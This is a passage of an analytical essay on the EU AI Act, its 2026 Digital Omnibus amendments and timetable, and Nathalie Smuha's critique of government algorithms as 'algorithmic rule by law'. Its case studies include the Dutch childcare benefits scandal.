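Many of the Act's critics think it is too strict. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that the EU's many precautionary technology laws hold its companies back. One of his examples was the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, has said that the Act may set the regulatory bar too high and leave companies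 with too little legal certainty to go ahead.

Smuha and Yeung criticize the same threshold for the opposite reason. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They call this figure arbitrary because smaller models can also do widespread harm. They also share Mazzini's worry about uncertainty, since a provider who has to guess what "acceptable" means faces legal risk.

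A law can be expensive and still protect people badly if the money goes on documents that nobody reads, so the AI Act's cost does not show that it protects anyone. Smuha and Yeung predict something like this, with a flourishing market for consultants who sell compliance. As a remedy, Draghi's argument points to fewer or later duties, whereas Smuha's points to duties whose results an outsider can check, which would cost some firms more.

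The competitiveness case and the chapter's verdict are both forecasts, since neither side had evidence about the Act in operation. Draghi published his report in September 2024, five months before the first prohibitions applied, and Europe lagged behind the US in AI well before the Act existed.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The side that wanted relief was the first to win a change in the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Commission, 2025). The Parliament and the Council adopted the final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

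In the preamble, lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out for consultation only in May.

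The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also sets out in part, is as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties and the right to complain |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
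| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, benefits and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices |

In December 2026, the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply. The requirements for high-risk systems and the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights do not. The right to an explanation is formally in force, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before then.

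Some of the other amendments directly concern the 2021 demands. The new bans, a response to "nudification" apps, add protection that the original Act lacked. Deployers that assess effects on fundamental rights may now reuse parts of their data protection assessment, which saves work but adds to Smuha's worry about box-ticking. Providers that exempt their own systems must still register them, but the public entry no longer has to summarise their reasons. Authorities can request the full assessment, which people affected by the system cannot look up.

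Smuha and Yeung wrote that no evidence of the Act's effectiveness would be available before the end of 2026, because most of its provisions would apply only from that summer. Under the new dates, evidence on listed high-risk uses cannot begin to accumulate until December 2027. Researchers can already study how authorities enforce the prohibitions, but that would reveal little about self-assessment, which the chapter mainly criticises.

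Many systems will remain outside the rules even after 2027. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a hiring tool that only private employers use has no final date for compliance. Frequent software updates may end the exemption for many products, depending on what authorities regard as a significant change, but providers still have a reason to release early and change little afterwards.

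The delay already supports one part of the chapter, Smuha and Yeung's prediction that voluntary standards would in practice determine how much protection people received. When the standards were late, lawmakers postponed the protection.

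## How government algorithms can undermine the rule of law

The AI Act imposes largely the same duties on public and private providers of AI. Smuha objects that public authorities are different because they apply the law to people, and the rule of law exists to restrain them. Her book *Algorithmic Rule By Law* examines how that restraint changes under algorithmic regulation, her term for public authorities' use of algorithmic systems to apply and enforce law. The term covers simple spreadsheets as well as machine learning, and systems that only advise officials as well as those that decide automatically.

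### Harm to a shared interest

The book builds on an earlier article, *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), about the kinds of harm that AI can do. The article gives the example of a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. Each person the police wrongly stop because of it suffers individual harm, and together these harms are a collective harm to the group. Societal harm also affects people the system never scans, because they too have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Damage to democracy or the rule of law is also a societal harm.

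EU law relies mainly on injured individuals to sue, and Smuha gives three reasons why they may not. They may be unaware of the harm or unable to prove it. The injury to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. They may have consented to the practice for some personal benefit, which leaves everyone else unprotected. She takes her remedies from environmental law, which faces the same difficulty when nobody can show that pollution injured them personally. For AI, she proposes mandatory impact assessments, independent monitoring, and rights to information, participation and access to courts that do not depend on proof of individual harm.

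Any unlawful decision by an official does some damage to the public's interest in lawful government, so the concept needs a limit. In the book, Smuha bases that limit on scale. Courts can correct occasional violations, but if a program repeats one across a whole population, people may no longer be able to rely on the law.

### Turning legal text into code

In *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, the book's central chapter, Smuha (2024) tests algorithmic regulation against six principles that make up the rule of law in the EU.

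| Principle | What authorities must do | One of Smuha's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Follow the law and act proportionately | Indiana's automated welfare checks treated a missed phone call as a refusal to cooperate, which led to a denial of benefits |
| Legal certainty | Apply clear rules predictably | A faulty Swedish system wrongly stopped benefits for up to 70,000 unemployed people |
| Non-arbitrariness | Act reasonably and give reasons | Poland's system for profiling jobseekers had no entry for homelessness, so officials entered some other obstacle |
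| Equality before the law | Treat like cases alike | England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020, but not for the smallest classes, which put state schools at a disadvantage |
| Judicial review | Allow independent courts to examine decisions | An English court rejected a claim about bias in police facial recognition for lack of evidence, though the manufacturer kept the details secret; a higher court disagreed |
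| Separation of powers | Accept checks by parliament and the courts | The US immigration agency removed "release" from the recommendations its detention software could make |

Many of these problems begin when someone translates a legal text into code. Belgian law, for example, lets migrants apply for a residence permit from within the country in "exceptional circumstances". The legislature chose a broad term so that officials could deal with situations it had not foreseen. Anyone who automated the rule would have to decide in advance which circumstances count and what data would prove them. If a war broke out in an applicant's home country after the program was finished, an official could consider whether that was exceptional, but the program could take the war into account only if its designers had provided for it.

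Machine learning makes these choices harder to see because nobody writes down a definition of "exceptional". The designers still choose which past cases the system learns from and what result it should optimise. Smuha objects that people's rights may then depend on how closely they resemble others rather than on their own situation.

Authorities can ignore a person's circumstances even without a computer. In a 2021 asylum case, German authorities had refused protection because the number of casualties in the applicant's region was too low relative to its population. The EU Court of Justice ruled that they could not systematically rely on a single number like this. Smuha fears that a program using many such numbers would look more objective while still ignoring the person's circumstances.

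Some of her examples are plain errors, so we learn less from them about the nature of code. In Idaho, a formula for disability budgets subtracted $8,095 when a person had an additional neurological impairment. Any caseworker would have noticed that this was backwards. Proper testing would also have caught the mistake, though it could not settle what "exceptional" means.

### The five pathologies

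Smuha contrasts the rule of law with rule by law, in which governments use law as an instrument of power without its protective purpose. Algorithmic rule by law is her name for algorithmic regulation that has this effect while keeping the appearance of legality. She identifies five features, which she calls pathologies:

- **Primacy of techno-rationality.** Authorities treat applying the law as a calculation and put efficiency above rights and fair treatment.
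- **Supremacy of coders.** Discretion moves from trained officials to the people who design the system, often at a private company.
- **Automation of legalism.** The system enforces the letter of the rule, and officials lose the ability to make exceptions that its purpose would justify.
- **Deficit of accountability.** Important decisions happen during design, where parliaments, courts and the public rarely see them.
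- **Systemic vulnerability.** A government can change the rules for everyone by changing the software, and its successors inherit the infrastructure.

"Supremacy of coders" is the least convincing of these labels. Programmers usually work for someone, and Smuha adds that their employers may hold the real power. The US immigration agency, for example, altered its detention software to carry out a presidential order. Her concern is more persuasive when an authority buys a system it does not understand, because the supplier may then decide legal questions that no official has considered. According to a review of the book in The Progressive Post, the resulting losses of accountability are "buried in procurement contracts and technical specifications".

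Smuha doubts that keeping an official in charge of the final decision would solve the problem. Officials with heavy caseloads have little time to question a recommendation, and may have to justify any departure from it. Researchers interviewed Berlin police about KrimPro, which predicts where burglaries will occur. One interviewee said he risked nothing by following a prediction he thought stupid, since nobody would blame him for the result. But the researchers also studied a predictive system in the Dutch police, where officers treated the software more as a partner. They attributed the difference to each organisation's social norms, which suggests that managers can prevent some of the legalism Smuha describes.

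### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used to pay parents an advance on their childcare allowance after minimal checks, and settle the final amount later. After a large fraud by a criminal group came to light in 2013, the authority became much stricter. The law said that parents owed "the entire amount of the recovery". The authority took this to mean that parents who could not prove some of their hours or costs had to repay the allowance for the whole year, even if they had acted in good faith. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reported, based on the Dutch parliamentary inquiry, that 15 per cent of parents faced demands for repayment. Many fell into serious debt. The Dutch government has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

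The tax authority also used a program that had learned from past applications to pick out those likely to contain errors or fraud. The program used citizenship as one of its indicators and singled out applicants of foreign origin for closer scrutiny. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data, including keeping records of the dual nationality of 1.4 million people.

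The program therefore influenced whom officials investigated, while the all-or-nothing rule determined how much those parents had to repay. The rule would have ruined parents even without the program, because some came under suspicion in other ways. For example, officials stopped the allowances of about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency, and a government-appointed committee later found that the officials had shown institutional bias. If the rule had not existed, the program would still have discriminated, but families would not have lost a year's allowance over a missing receipt.

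Smuha acknowledges that authorities can be harsh and discriminatory without algorithms, and she mainly describes the system as increasing the scale of an existing injustice. In places she goes further, writing that the system codified the rule in an overly legalistic way and that using such systems removes the possibility of a sound proportionality assessment. Her own account does not support this, because the tax authority and the courts had already ruled out such an assessment. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect citizens.

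Two of the pathologies fit the case well. Parents could not see why the program had selected them, which made discrimination hard to challenge, and the authority prioritized catching fraud quickly over treating people fairly. The scandal is weaker evidence for the supremacy of coders, since Smuha points to no decision that programmers made in place of officials. The legalism was severe, but officials and judges were responsible for it.

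### Deliberate misuse

In *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, Smuha (2026) treats the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as the result of negligence, not an intent to persecute parents. She contrasts it with governments that use algorithms for illiberal ends under the pretext of efficiency. Her examples are Hungary's plan to monitor Pride gatherings with facial recognition and the use of algorithms by the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to end research grants related to equity and diversity.

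The Hungarian parliament did pass such a law in March 2025, banning Pride events and allowing police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Budapest Pride went ahead in June with a very large crowd, and the police later said they would not penalise participants. The law is a clear case of rule by law, but it does not illustrate the concealment that Smuha describes, because the government announced its purpose.

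The American example is closer to her description. Court records in a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants showed that DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT whether projects were related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The administration's hostility to such projects was public, but applicants could not have known that a chatbot's short answer would count against them.

Smuha accepts that the president's order already required officials to detain more people, but in her view, removing "release" from the immigration software made it even harder for them to act differently when someone's circumstances called for it. With such software, a government that wants to change a policy quickly no longer has to persuade thousands of officials, some of whom might object.

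### The case for using code

Human officials are biased too, and two of them may decide the same case differently. A program applies the same rules to everyone and cannot take a bribe. Researchers can also run it on thousands of past cases to see whom it disadvantages, which they can't do with a caseworker's private judgement.

One of Smuha's own examples suggests that officials' prejudices are much easier to prove when they are written into software. About 158 Dutch municipalities looked for welfare fraud with what was essentially an elaborate spreadsheet. It rated people as more suspicious if they drove a taxi, worked as a hairdresser or lived in a poor area. Researchers who examined the source code also found hidden fields for "native" and "foreigner".

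But outsiders can inspect code only if they can obtain it. A Belgian law professor who specialises in access to public information repeatedly tried and failed to get documents on OASIS, a system for detecting social security fraud. In London, the borough of Hackney refused to release a manual for software that identified children at risk, partly to protect the supplier's commercial interests.

Evidence on whether algorithms make decisions more uniform is also mixed. Poland introduced its profiling system partly because local job offices were treating unemployed people differently. Afterwards, the share of people assigned to the middle category still ranged from 33 to 96 per cent between offices. Differences between local populations may explain some of this, but interviews showed that officials asked and explained the questions in different ways. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers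 found that a child welfare algorithm on its own would have produced larger racial disparities than the staff did. This finding disproves the claim that algorithms are always fairer than staff, but it does not show that staff are usually fairer than algorithms.

Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, warn legal theorists against exaggerating how conceptually new code is. They criticise three other scholars, one of whom has written of the "death of law", and focus on technology that makes breaking a rule impossible, such as a golf cart that cannot leave its path. They set automated legal decisions aside, so their article is not a reply to Smuha. Their caution still applies to her more sweeping claims, such as that the very nature of law changes when algorithms apply it. Most of what she describes is an old problem of bureaucracy, which algorithms make faster, larger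 and harder to see.

Smuha says she deliberately chose examples of algorithms endangering the rule of law, and that these do not show that every use of algorithms harms it. She also does not claim that algorithms cause democracies to decline. Her examples therefore establish that the danger is real, but not how common it is. She accepts that automation can also prevent corruption and make decisions more consistent.

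She still disagrees with the defenders of code about discretion. A program that holds officials to a rule prevents favouritism, but it also prevents them from sparing someone whom the rule treats unjustly. It guarantees only that officials follow the program, which may itself depart from the law. Defenders could answer that the program should refer unusual cases to an official. That would meet much of her objection, provided the program can identify those cases and the official has the time and authority to disagree with it.

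### The safeguards in European law

In *Legal Safeguards in the EU Legal Order*, Smuha (2024) examines two areas of EU law that could help: the rules that defend the rule of law in member states, and those that protect people from the risks of data processing and AI. She concludes in the final chapter, *Conclusions* (2024), that neither is adequate, largely because most remedies come after the damage is done.

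The EU's most drastic measure against a member state is to suspend its voting rights, but this requires the other governments to agree unanimously that the state has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. Infringement proceedings, in which the European Commission takes a state to the Court of Justice, are more practical but slow. The Commission must also show a breach of EU law, which may be difficult when a national office applies national welfare rules.

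The Conditionality Regulation of 2020 allows the EU to withhold money when breaches of the rule of law seriously threaten its budget. The Council used it in December 2022 to suspend about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary. Because the breach must affect the budget in this way, the regulation is a poor fit for most harmful algorithms. Smuha suggests exploring its use where a state builds a harmful algorithm with EU funds, which is realistic because the EU finances the digitalisation of public services.

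Data protection law is more directly useful. The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on people. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. This may help people whose cases were nominally decided by an official. But enforcement remains short of resources, as Smuha notes. It can also come late. The Dutch fine came almost two years after the government had accepted that the victims needed compensation. The AI Act applies before a system goes into use, but it relies mostly on self-assessment.

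The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, addresses the shared interests more directly. States that join must act to prevent AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. They must also assess risks, provide remedies and consider whether some uses need a ban. These duties cover public authorities, but the convention gives each state wide freedom in how to meet them and exempts activities that protect national security. It has no court of its own where a benefit claimant could bring a case. Its definition of AI, like the AI Act's, probably excludes simple programs such as the Dutch municipal spreadsheet.

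### Smuha's remedies

Smuha offers general directions for reform. She wants citizens to have a say before an authority automates a type of decision, with firm limits that protect minorities from the majority. She also wants someone outside the development team to review how the designers translated the law into code, and authorities to document those choices, because a judge may otherwise be unable to reconstruct them. In her view, courts should be able to examine a whole system, not only the decision about the person who sued, and public-interest groups should be able to bring cases without showing individual harm. A Dutch court did something similar in February 2020, when it ruled for civil society groups and struck down the legal basis of SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud.

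In the childcare scandal, a review of the program's design could have revealed that it used citizenship before anyone was affected. A case against the whole system could have exposed a pattern that individual parents could not see. Neither would have corrected the all-or-nothing rule, which was not hidden in code and had been approved by the courts. Smuha's call to preserve officials' discretion is more relevant to that rule, but only if the law lets officials consider hardship and their superiors give them time to do so.

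Deliberate abuse is harder to prevent, because a government that wants to misuse an algorithm may also control the bodies that review it. Smuha therefore wants EU institutions and private citizens to be able to enforce the safeguards alongside national authorities. She accepts that this would still leave some risk, and suggests that governments may have to keep algorithms out of certain kinds of decisions, though she does not specify which.
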